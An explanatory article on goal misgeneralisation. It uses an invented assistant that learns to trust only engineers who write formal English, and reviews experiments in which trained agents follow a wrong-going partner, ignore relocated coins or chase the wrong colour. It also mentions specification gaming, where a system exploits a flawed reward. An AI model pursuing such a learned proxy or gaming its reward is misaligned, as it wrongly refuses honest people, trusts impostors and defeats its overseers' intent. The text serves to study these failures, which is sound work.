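# Goal misgeneralisation from proxy selection criteria: how an AI can learn to trust only people who fit a narrow profile

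## What does it mean to learn the wrong goal from a narrow set of examples?

Goal misgeneralisation is a machine learning failure in which a system learns a goal other than the one its developers intended, even though the feedback on its training examples was correct. Nothing looks wrong during training because both goals lead to the same behaviour there. When the system later encounters a situation where the goals lead to different behaviour, it competently does the wrong thing. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in game-playing agents, but it can also affect a system that sorts people.

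In an invented example, a company trains an assistant to decide whose requests to trust, such as requests to reset a password or release a file. The trainers collect ten thousand past requests and correctly label each one "trust" if the person was honest and entitled to ask, or "refuse" if not. Because the company ran its pilot in the engineering department, every trusted person in the examples is an engineer who writes formal English. The refused requests all came from outsiders who were not engineers and wrote carelessly. Nobody planned this pattern. After training, the assistant gives the right answer on almost every example.

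Two different rules would produce that record. The trainers intended "trust people who are honest and entitled to ask", but the assistant may have learned "trust engineers who write formal English". Both rules give the same answer on all ten thousand examples. They give different answers when an honest warehouse clerk asks for a delivery record she is entitled to see, in the dialect she speaks at home. An assistant following the learned rule would refuse her. It would also trust a fraudster who poses as an engineer and writes formal English. This second error is easy to overlook because complaints tend to come from the people a system shuts out.

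The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system learned from and how often each occurred. In this example, it consists of requests from one department and from careless outsiders. When the company opens the assistant to the warehouse, the mix of requests changes, and this difference between training and use is a *distribution shift*. Being an engineer who writes formal English is a *proxy*, a feature that accompanies the intended one in training but may not later. Because this proxy consists of surface features of a person, it is also a *profile*. The clerk's request is a *distinguishing case*, an example where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour.

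### How correct examples leave the goal open

A distinguishing case has an exact definition in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. A situation is distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short of the best attainable true score by more than a fixed amount, C. The definition is deliberately one-sided because what matters is whether training in a situation ever penalises the proxy, and training in a non-distinguishing situation never does. The worrying shift is from training where distinguishing cases make up a share α close to zero to later use where they make up a share β close to one.

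The share in training need not be exactly zero. If five of the ten thousand requests had come from trusted clerks, an assistant that got only those five wrong would still score 99.95%, and few trainers would keep training to fix them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem assumes that total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training can stop at any policy (any way of choosing actions) within ε of the best. Then, whenever α is no larger than ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in later use and misses the best true score there by more than β times C. The theorem shows that training can stop at such a policy, but not how often real training does.

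A set of correct examples may fit more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a toy case in which an assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from her past bookings. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In one training example, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her true weights give these three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, so the non-stop flight wins. The same flight also wins with weights of +1, −5 and +2, which describe someone who likes paying more and flying at night, because the scores are then 9, 1 and 3.

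The other training example also fits both sets of weights. In both examples, Alice chose the only non-stop flight, so her bookings show a lot about her preference on stops but very little about her preferences on price or time of day. If the assistant has the second set of weights and must choose between two non-stop flights, it picks an expensive night flight over a cheap day flight, which is the opposite of what Alice wants.

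*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. It defines two goals as ambiguous over a set of training situations if the same policies are best for both goals in every one of those situations. Suppose that somewhere outside the set, every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. Then a training method that guarantees only the best behaviour inside the set may produce a capable agent that misgeneralises outside it.

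### Two definitions

Two 2022 papers supply the definitions in common use. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure for reinforcement learning only. An agent misgeneralises its goal if, in a changed environment, it earns low reward while its behaviour remains goal-directed. To define "goal-directed", Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a record of the agent's behaviour. The first is that the agent is pursuing some unknown reward function, and the second is that it is a device carrying out a fixed policy. They calculate how probable the record is on each explanation, averaging over candidate reward functions for the first and candidate policies for the second. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the record is more probable on the first explanation. They concede that the test is of limited practical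 use, because the starting probabilities are hard to choose and the computation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues use two notions to build a definition meant to cover any learning system. A system is *capable* of a task if a little adjustment, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), is enough to make it do the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any adjustment. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new situation, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They call their account of capability provisional. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything, so saying that the assistant's goal is to trust engineers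 describes a pattern in what it does.

The definitions differ mainly in whether they require that the system could have done the intended task, which affects how to classify the invented assistant's failure. If a few dozen examples from the warehouse would teach it to tell honest clerks from dishonest ones, then it already had the ability and was using it for the wrong goal. But if the assistant sees only a job title and the text of a message, and neither carries any information about honesty or entitlement, no amount of adjustment would help. Shah and colleagues would call that a failure of capability, though the harm to the clerk is the same in both cases.

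Yes-or-no decisions may also be too simple to involve a goal. Langosco and colleagues prefer to study reinforcement learning partly because goals and capabilities are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues apply the term "goal misgeneralisation" more broadly, including to image classifiers that learned the wrong visual cue. Their usage fits the assistant better, though it stretches the word "goal".

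### Failing at the task and succeeding at another

Suppose the clerk writes in Portuguese. An assistant that knows too little Portuguese might garble the message and decide more or less at random, which is a failure of capability. An assistant with a failure of goal understands the message, works out that she is not an engineer, and consistently sends her a fluent refusal.

Mikulik (2019), in a short note called *2-D Robustness*, argued that these failures lie on separate axes, so more robustness is not always an improvement. He suggested that, for some systems, total confusion in a new situation may be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how more robustness could do harm in an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting what will happen and the other predicting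 how much reward it will bring. Improving the first model would ordinarily reduce capability failures. But if the second is biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more skilfully towards the wrong end. Similarly, an upgrade that helped the invented assistant recognise formal English would make it turn the clerk away more reliably.

The line between failures of capability and failures of objective is not sharp. A reader of Mikulik's note asked whether every failure of capability could be redescribed as a failure of objective. Another replied that in practice one can often distinguish them by experimenting with fine-tuning or prompting. Shah and colleagues include a similar test in their definition.

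The distinction is older than its present name. Langosco and colleagues trace related public discussion to 2016 posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and by 2018 Christiano was separating "benign" from "malign" failures of generalisation. Much of the early discussion concerned mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a trained model searches for the best way to meet an objective of its own. Neither 2022 definition depends on this possibility. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) used the terms "objective robustness" and "capability robustness". Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey first presented their experiments, including an agent that ran past the coin it had collected in training, under the title *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Rohin Shah proposed the term "goal misgeneralisation", which Langosco's group adopted partly to avoid confusion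 with errors in the reward.

### Flawed rewards, biased labels and overfitting

Errors in the reward lead to *specification gaming*, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward or instructions. If the company had rewarded its assistant for every request it closed without a complaint, the assistant might have learned to trust anyone likely to complain, because doing so would earn it the reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system that games its specification scores well on its reward while behaving badly, whereas one that has misgeneralised its goal scores badly on the reward once the situation changes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified one.

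The word "proxy" can blur this contrast because it applies to both failures. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), goal misspecification means that a developer or user gives the system an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the developer's feedback is right, but the system learns a proxy on its own. One way to tell them apart is to ask how the trainers would have marked the clerk's request if it had been among the examples. In the invented case they would have marked it "trust", so the failure is misgeneralisation. Real cases can involve both, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows for a system that receives an imperfect goal and then also generalises badly from it.

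If clerks had appeared in the training examples, and the reviewers had marked honest clerks "refuse" because they disliked how clerks write, an assistant that turned clerks away would be doing what its labels trained it to do. That would not be goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting, perhaps because it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and did the same with a harmful one. But its labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and if they would have preferred the harmful answer, this was not goal misgeneralisation either. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers had disagreed among themselves, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

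The difference matters in practice because more examples from the same biased reviewers would only entrench the error. An observer who knows only that the assistant refuses clerks more often than engineers cannot tell which explanation is correct without examining the labels or the training examples.

The assistant's problem differs from overfitting in the textbook sense, where a model fits the accidents of particular training examples and so does well on those but poorly on fresh ones from the same source. The usual check for overfitting is a held-out test, in which the company trains the assistant on eight thousand of its ten thousand requests and tests it on the other two thousand. An assistant that had memorised individual requests would do badly. Langosco and colleagues describe a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where agents memorise sequences of actions if their training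 has too little variety. They treat enough variety to prevent this as a precondition of goal misgeneralisation.

The assistant that learned the profile passes the held-out test because the two thousand requests came from the same pilot, so the trusted people among them are again engineers who write formal English. If this is overfitting, the assistant has overfitted to the way the company selected its examples. Training on another ten thousand requests from the pilot would reduce memorising but wouldn't help the clerk. Since both rules do equally well on the test, the score gives the company no reason to believe the assistant learned one rather than the other. Shah and colleagues note that which rule training produces depends on chance effects, such as the model's random starting values, and on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some rules rather than others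 that fit the data equally well.

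## Why does a system learn the profile instead of the quality it stands for?

An assistant learns to trust engineers when the company gathers examples in which the profile and the quality almost always occur together, and the learning method then settles on the profile although it could have used the quality. Sometimes the examples are enough on their own, because the way the company gathers them can make the profile a better predictor than the quality.

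### What the selection of examples leaves out

Suppose a smaller pilot has 1,000 labelled people, made up of insiders, who fit the profile, and outsiders, who don't. The company took its trustworthy examples from the engineering department and its untrustworthy examples from a file of refused requests, all made by outsiders. The pilot also included ten trustworthy outsiders by accident. Later the company opens the assistant to everyone. Only 100 of the next 1,000 users are insiders, and 80% of each group is trustworthy.

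| | Fits the profile (insider) | Does not fit (outsider) |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 500 in training, 80 in use | 10 in training, 720 in use |
| Not trustworthy | 0 in training, 20 in use | 490 in training, 180 in use |

The intended rule and the profile rule give different answers only for trustworthy outsiders and untrustworthy insiders, so only these people can distinguish the two rules. They make up 10 of every 1,000 people in training and 740 of every 1,000 in use.

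In training, the profile rule is right for 990 people, or 99%. A rule that judges trustworthiness itself, perhaps by checking whether the person's account of the request is consistent, scores 95% if it gets one person in twenty wrong. A developer choosing between the two by score would pick the profile rule, and so would a training procedure that only maximises the score.

In use, the profile rule is right about 260 people in 1,000, made up of 80 trustworthy insiders and 180 untrustworthy outsiders. It rejects all 720 trustworthy outsiders and trusts all 20 untrustworthy insiders. The rule that reads trustworthiness is still right about roughly 950 people, and trusting everyone would be right about 800. The profile rule does so badly because fitting the profile carries no information about trustworthiness among the new users.

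With these numbers, even the best learner that uses both cues makes exactly the same decisions as the profile rule, assuming that the reading of trustworthiness errs equally often for everyone. All 500 insiders in training were trustworthy, so the learner has no grounds for refusing an insider, however bad the reading. Among outsiders, 10 were trustworthy and 490 were not, which gives odds of 1 to 49. A favourable reading is 19 times as likely for a trustworthy person as for an untrustworthy one (95% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 19 to 49. That is a probability of 28%, still under half, so the learner refuses. An unfavourable reading would have put the same outsider at about 0.1%, so the learner does take some account of the quality, but never enough to change a decision.

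If training included 26 trustworthy outsiders instead of 10, the learner would estimate that an outsider with a favourable reading is slightly more likely than not to be trustworthy, so it would trust those outsiders. In use, it would then judge about 935 people in 1,000 correctly instead of 260. It would still trust all 20 untrustworthy insiders, because training contained no untrustworthy insiders.

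### A better predictor, or only an equal one

In the worked example, the profile predicts better during training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, in which a model with the right rule cannot reach the best score on the training distribution because a misleading cue helps there. The paper contrasts this with *underspecification*, where a training procedure could return many different models that score equally well on held-out examples. If the company drops the ten trustworthy outsiders and the reading of trustworthiness becomes perfect, both rules score 100% and the example becomes a case of underspecification.

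Retraining helps distinguish the two situations. A structural failure should give every retrained copy the same defect. If the problem is underspecification, copies that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as their random starting values, can behave quite differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this pattern with stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to probe a particular behaviour. They found it in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A company with an underspecified pilot might therefore get a sound assistant by luck.

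An experiment on Coloured MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, resembles the structural case. The task is to say whether a digit is below five. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only the digit's shape can score at most 75%. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, where it matches the label in 80% of one batch of images and 90% of another, but it matches in only 10% of the test images. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports that an ordinarily trained network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, where guessing would score 50%. A network given only grey versions of the digits scored 73.0% on the test.

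### Why the cruder cue comes first

When the two cues predict equally well, Langosco and colleagues think that which one the system learns depends mostly on its inductive bias. They argue that goal misgeneralisation requires a proxy and training varied enough to produce robust capabilities, though these two conditions together are not sufficient. They consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every practical problem requires varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. They expect the learned proxy to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it uses simpler features or because it is "denser", meaning that it provides feedback more often. For example, a job title appears on every request the assistant receives, but evidence of honesty may appear in only a few.

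Which rule is easiest to learn depends on the learning method. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by at least three features: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or the object's location. It learned to use location, and did no better than guessing when the objects moved. Its design let it treat each position in the image separately. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken that shortcut.

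Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on held-out examples from the training distribution but fails on examples that differ systematically from them. They trace inductive bias to the network's design, its training data, the loss (the error that training reduces) and the procedure that reduces it. They argue that collecting more data rarely removes a shortcut, because large datasets contain systematic biases too.

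Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it predicts the label, from its *availability*, how easily it can be extracted from the input, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated artificial data with two features to study these properties separately. The intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The shortcut predicted it less often, but they made it more available by amplifying its signal. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

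Networks relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when it was amplified 64-fold relative to the intended feature, and deeper networks did so more. Similarly, in images containing a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, making the circle larger was enough to bias a standard image network towards it, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. Amplification in this sense includes repetition, and text usually repeats a profile. For example, an engineer's request may show the profile in the job title, the signature and the phrasing of every sentence.

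Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside an artificial dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose. Gathering examples from one department may therefore make the profile both a better predictor and easier to learn. The paper also found that its measure of availability can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. If a profile is made of several cues, a check that finds the job title might thus overlook the dialect.

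A network can rely on a simple cue even when more accurate ones are available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two classes with it. In one of their artificial datasets, a single straight cut on one cue gave 95% accuracy, while each of the other cues gave 100% but needed a boundary with six pieces. Small networks trained on all the cues scored about 95%. Their accuracy dropped to 50% when the experimenters shuffled the simple cue among the examples, so the networks had ignored the perfect cues. The same kind of network reached 100% when the simple cue was removed, so relying on that cue had reduced accuracy even on the training distribution.

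Harshay Shah and colleagues found the same exclusive reliance in larger networks trained on composite images, with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Every network they tried used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. They also point out that such a network stays confident even when all the complex cues contradict the simple one. An assistant with this bias would refuse the warehouse clerk with no sign of doubt, no matter how much else in her request supported trusting her.

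It is less clear how far these results extend. Harshay Shah's group established them on data built for the purpose and only conjectured that they hold more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the use of such data to the lack of a rigorous general definition of a feature, and provides a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity might also affect groups of people without any proxy. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a model can do worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of requests from clerks and engineers might still treat the clerks worse if their requests were harder to classify.

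### How an early cue uses up the error

A learner that has picked up the profile could in principle go on to learn the quality as well. Logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no decisions, shows why this may happen very slowly. It multiplies each cue x by a weight w and adds the results to give a score s. It then converts the score into a probability of trust, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Let the label y be 1 for "trust" and 0 for "refuse". Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to the weight of cue j is (p − y)x_j, so each training step changes that weight by

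Δw_j = η (y − p) x_j

where η is a small step size. The factor (y − p) is the error that remains on the example, and it is the same for every cue. Once one cue has brought p close to y, the other cues have almost no error left to learn from.

Suppose the profile has the value +3 for an insider and −3 for an outsider, while the quality has the value +1 or −1. The profile's values are larger because it shows in so many parts of a request. The assistant now reads the quality without error. Training starts with weights of zero and uses only the 990 people for whom the two cues agree. At first p is 0.5 for everyone, so the error is 0.5. The profile's weight grows three times as fast as the quality's and multiplies a cue three times as large, so the profile accounts for nine-tenths of the score throughout training.

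When p reaches 0.99 for a trustworthy insider, the score is about 4.60, of which the profile contributes 4.14 and the quality 0.46. The error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the quality's weight is growing at a fiftieth of its original speed. A trustworthy outsider now gets a score of −4.14 + 0.46 = −3.68, which corresponds to a 2.5% probability of trust. Further training on the same 990 people doesn't change the nine-to-one split between profile and quality.

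The assistant's error on each of the ten trustworthy outsiders is 0.975, so together they affect the weights about as much as the other 990 people do (9.75 against 9.9). They raise the weight of the quality and lower that of the profile, and a logistic regression trained for long enough would end up relying on the quality. But training often stops once the score is good enough, and the score here is already 99%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this problem in their theorem about rare distinguishing cases, and they propose to address it by training on the situations a policy handles worst.

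Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the calculation is a limited guide to neural networks. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, but that adding one nonlinear hidden layer produced a bias towards the available feature. In their data, the two features disagreed often enough for a linear model to weigh them properly. Longer training may also help a network less than it helps logistic regression. *Gradient Starvation* includes a small demonstration in which shifting the data points slightly let a straight line separate two classes using one dimension. A network with 500 hidden units then did not use the other dimension, even after longer training, a change of optimiser and several standard safeguards against overfitting.

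Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and a fraction λ also contains a second. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either one proves membership. In their equations, the second feature's weight grows at the rate λz/(1 + e^(z(α + β))), where α and β measure how far the network has learned the first and second features, and z is the weight of the hidden unit that detects them. As α grows, the denominator grows exponentially and the network nearly stops learning the second feature.

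They also derived an upper limit on the network's confidence about examples with only the second feature. If a tenth of the examples contain that feature, and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the first, the limit is 72%. If only a hundredth do, the limit is 52%, barely above chance. The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that the network's units already separate the two classes when training starts.

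An experiment with photographs gave a more extreme result. Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every picture of a dog and darkened every picture of a cat, then trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. The training pictures still contained the whiskers, ears and everything else that distinguishes the animals. The network scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones.

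The later *Gradient Starvation* paper defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proves that, in a simplified network trained with cross-entropy, the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker. Its test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, closely matches the worked example. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures, or 0.85%. An ordinarily trained network was right for 94.6% of test pictures overall but only 40.4% of those in its worst group, blond men. Changing the penalty used in training raised the worst-group figure to 83.2% and lowered the overall figure by about three points. The training pictures therefore held enough information to do much better, although the experimenters had tuned the new penalty separately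 for each hair colour.

The same tendency is useful when the dominant cue is the right one. A network that neglects weaker patterns avoids learning the quirks of individual examples, and both papers on gradient starvation suggest that this helps explain why large networks generalise as well as they do. A learning method with no preference for simple and frequent cues would probably be worse at most tasks, so removing the preference altogether is not an obvious fix.

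### Does pretraining supply the right concept?

The networks in these experiments mostly learned their task from scratch. A modern language model first goes through *pretraining* on a huge amount of text, including many descriptions of honest and dishonest people. One can argue that such a model has something close to the human concept of trustworthiness before it is fine-tuned on the company's examples. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect that concept to a decision, and the model would not have to rely on the crudest cue.

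In the gradient calculation, pretraining would have to make the quality the stronger signal for this to work. If the quality had the value ±3 and the profile ±1, the same training on 990 people would give a trustworthy outsider a 97.5% probability of being trusted. Consistent with this, Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when two image features predicted the label equally well, networks typically favoured the one that was easier to read from the network before training. Pretraining changes which features are easy to read at the start of fine-tuning.

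But the text that teaches a model about honesty also teaches it about engineers, formal English and regional dialects, so the profile becomes easier to recognise too. The argument holds only if honesty becomes easier to recognise than the profile, and judging whether someone is honest takes much more inference than recognising a job title.

Early evidence from language models went against the argument. BERT, a widely used pretrained model, scored well on a test of understanding arguments by relying on cue words such as "not". Its performance fell to chance once researchers removed the superficial correlations. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2020 that pretraining like that used for BERT and GPT-2 had not solved the problem.

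A later test gave a more mixed result. Rohin Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. The prompt told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher could also handle expressions with one or three unknowns, so it had not learned the rule "ask exactly two questions". But when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fitted the rule "ask at least one question", which every example followed but which contradicted the written instruction when there were no unknowns.

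Gopher's result supports part of the argument for pretraining, since the model generalised sensibly in two of the three new situations. But the model also followed a pattern in a narrow set of examples when its instructions called for something else. Gradient starvation cannot explain this error, because the examples were only in the prompt and no weights changed. These results show that pretraining doesn't rule out the failure, but both models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the results don't show how common it is now. Experiments that fine-tune newer models on narrow examples test the argument more directly.

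Pretraining also helps less when even the best learner would make the mistake. In the worked example, the best learner rejects trustworthy outsiders because a reading with 5% error cannot overcome odds of 1 to 49. A better grasp of honesty would change those decisions only if it brought the error below 2%. If the request contains too little evidence of honesty for that, a model that fits the company's examples as well as possible will still rely on the profile.

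## What happened when trained agents followed the wrong cue?

In the experiment closest to misplaced trust, an agent in a simulated 3D world trained with a partner that always went the right way, and it learned to follow that partner. After training, researchers replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way. The agent still followed, even though it could observe the penalty it received for each wrong step. Agents trained on simple video games have made similar mistakes with directions, places, colours and objects.

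### A partner that had never been wrong

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, built a world of bumpy ground and obstacles in which an agent earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in a cyclic order. The order changes with each episode, and the agent has to discover it. The first sphere it enters always earns +1. After that, each correct sphere earns +1 and each wrong one −1. After a wrong sphere, the agent continues as if it had just entered its first sphere. Five spheres allow 24 cyclic orders, but the agent can follow the correct order in either direction, so a random choice has a one in twelve chance of being correct.

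The partner is a scripted bot with access to the correct order. During training it appeared and disappeared at random within each episode, so that the agent would learn to remember the route. The agent got no reward for following the partner, but it was also trained to predict the partner's position relative to its own, which pushed the network to keep track of the partner. Agents trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres altogether, and agents that had a partner but no prediction task ignored it and scored nothing. Agents that had both began learning the task by copying the partner.

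Bhoopchand's team measured how much an agent gained from its partner with the formula

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the partner's own score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. An agent that ignores its partner gets about 0, one that can only follow gets about 0.75, and one that follows and then remembers gets about 1. In a small empty world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 during training, then approached 1, and finally fell back towards 0 as the agent learned to find the order by experiment.

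The team's best imitator did not reach that last stage. Its training made the worlds harder whenever the measure rose above a threshold, which kept the measure between 0.75 and 0.85. The same team's earlier and fuller account, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes a simpler version in which only the size of the world grew, and reports that the steady supply of new tasks stopped the agent from becoming independent. This counted as success because the team wanted a good imitator, but it also kept the agent reliant on a partner that was never wrong.

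Shah and colleagues tested the best imitator with three kinds of partner: an expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. They used five spheres and ran 100 random seeds for each kind. The partner now stayed for the whole episode. With the expert, the agent typically visited the spheres correctly on its first try. With the anti-expert, it followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next and scored far worse than a random policy. Under the reward rules, following an anti-expert through ten spheres would score 1 − 9 = −8, whereas an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

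The agent's observations included its own past reward, so it had the information it needed, and that information was easy to use. After each penalty, two of the four other spheres would have earned a reward, and the anti-expert headed for one of the two that would not. An agent that avoided its partner's sphere and picked at random from the other three would have been right two times in three. Shah's group would have wanted the agent to follow its partner until the first penalty and then explore for itself. For contrast, they also turned the agent's view upside down. It then got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of capability that lost it very little reward.

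In one related test by the original team, the partner took the correct route for half an episode and then began to go wrong, and the agent kept following. In another, the partner demonstrated a wrong route and left, and the agent went on repeating that route alone. The agent had no way of discounting a partner who moved steadily but went the wrong way. But according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, it could find and remember the correct route until random noise made up more than 30% of the partner's movement, although it had never trained with a noisy partner.

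Nobody set out to produce this failure. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe it in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* as behaviour "that we didn't design", and Bhoopchand and colleagues call it unsurprising because the agent had encountered only near-perfect experts. Most other demonstrations are weaker evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation occurs, since researchers designed them to produce it. One unplanned case can't establish a rate either, but it shows that the failure can occur in a project with other aims.

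The earlier worked example about trust had the same gap, because its training data contained no untrustworthy insiders. In the experiment, though, every training partner was of one kind, so the agent had no chance to learn to follow some partners and refuse others. The experiment shows an agent trusting a partner who didn't deserve it, but it doesn't test whether an agent would turn away honest outsiders.

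### Directions, places, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues produced the failure on purpose in simpler games. They adapted Procgen, a set of video games that generates new levels automatically, so an agent has to learn to play rather than memorise levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. The coin lay at the far right of every training level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made this much rarer.

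To measure how far the agent ignored the coin, the researchers compared it with an agent that couldn't see the coin, since any agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. The trained agent missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that had a memory. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. The failure therefore doesn't depend on one training method, and an agent may learn very little about an object even when it was present and rewarded in every level the agent played.

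In a maze game, the goal was to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The experimenters then varied the position of the cheese within a region around the corner during training, so that the corner was no longer a perfect guide. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A proxy can therefore persist even when a fair number of training levels contradict it, which is consistent with the calculations about rare trustworthy outsiders.

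A second maze removed position as a cue. The goal in training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. An assistant that had seen only engineers who write formal English would face a similar choice between an engineer who writes carelessly and a clerk who writes formally.

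Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) later weakened that reading in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. If the two vanish independently, an agent with no colour preference would still reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes, assuming it walks to whichever object it can see and chooses at random when it sees both or neither. The 89% figure is still evidence of a preference, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

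The researchers rebuilt the game with small mazes and clearly visible objects, which cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In one batch, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line, with training that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most were still good at reaching one of the two objects.

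Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives colour. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is strong in the red and green grids and absent from the blue one, so an agent can detect a yellow line from the green grid alone. In that grid a green line looks just like the line it trained on, so the agent heads for it and appears to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red grid finds the gem and appears to prefer colour. Which grid an agent came to rely on was arbitrary.

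Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation on 100 further agents trained against black backgrounds. An agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned something about shape. Agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, should have had no such ambiguity, yet they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers say they cannot explain the even split.

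The study shows that inferring a learned cue from a few tests is risky. Many of the agents had learned a cue that matched neither "colour" nor "shape", the categories the experimenters used. Similarly, an assistant that appears to favour engineers may be responding to a few recurring phrases. Training can also produce rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

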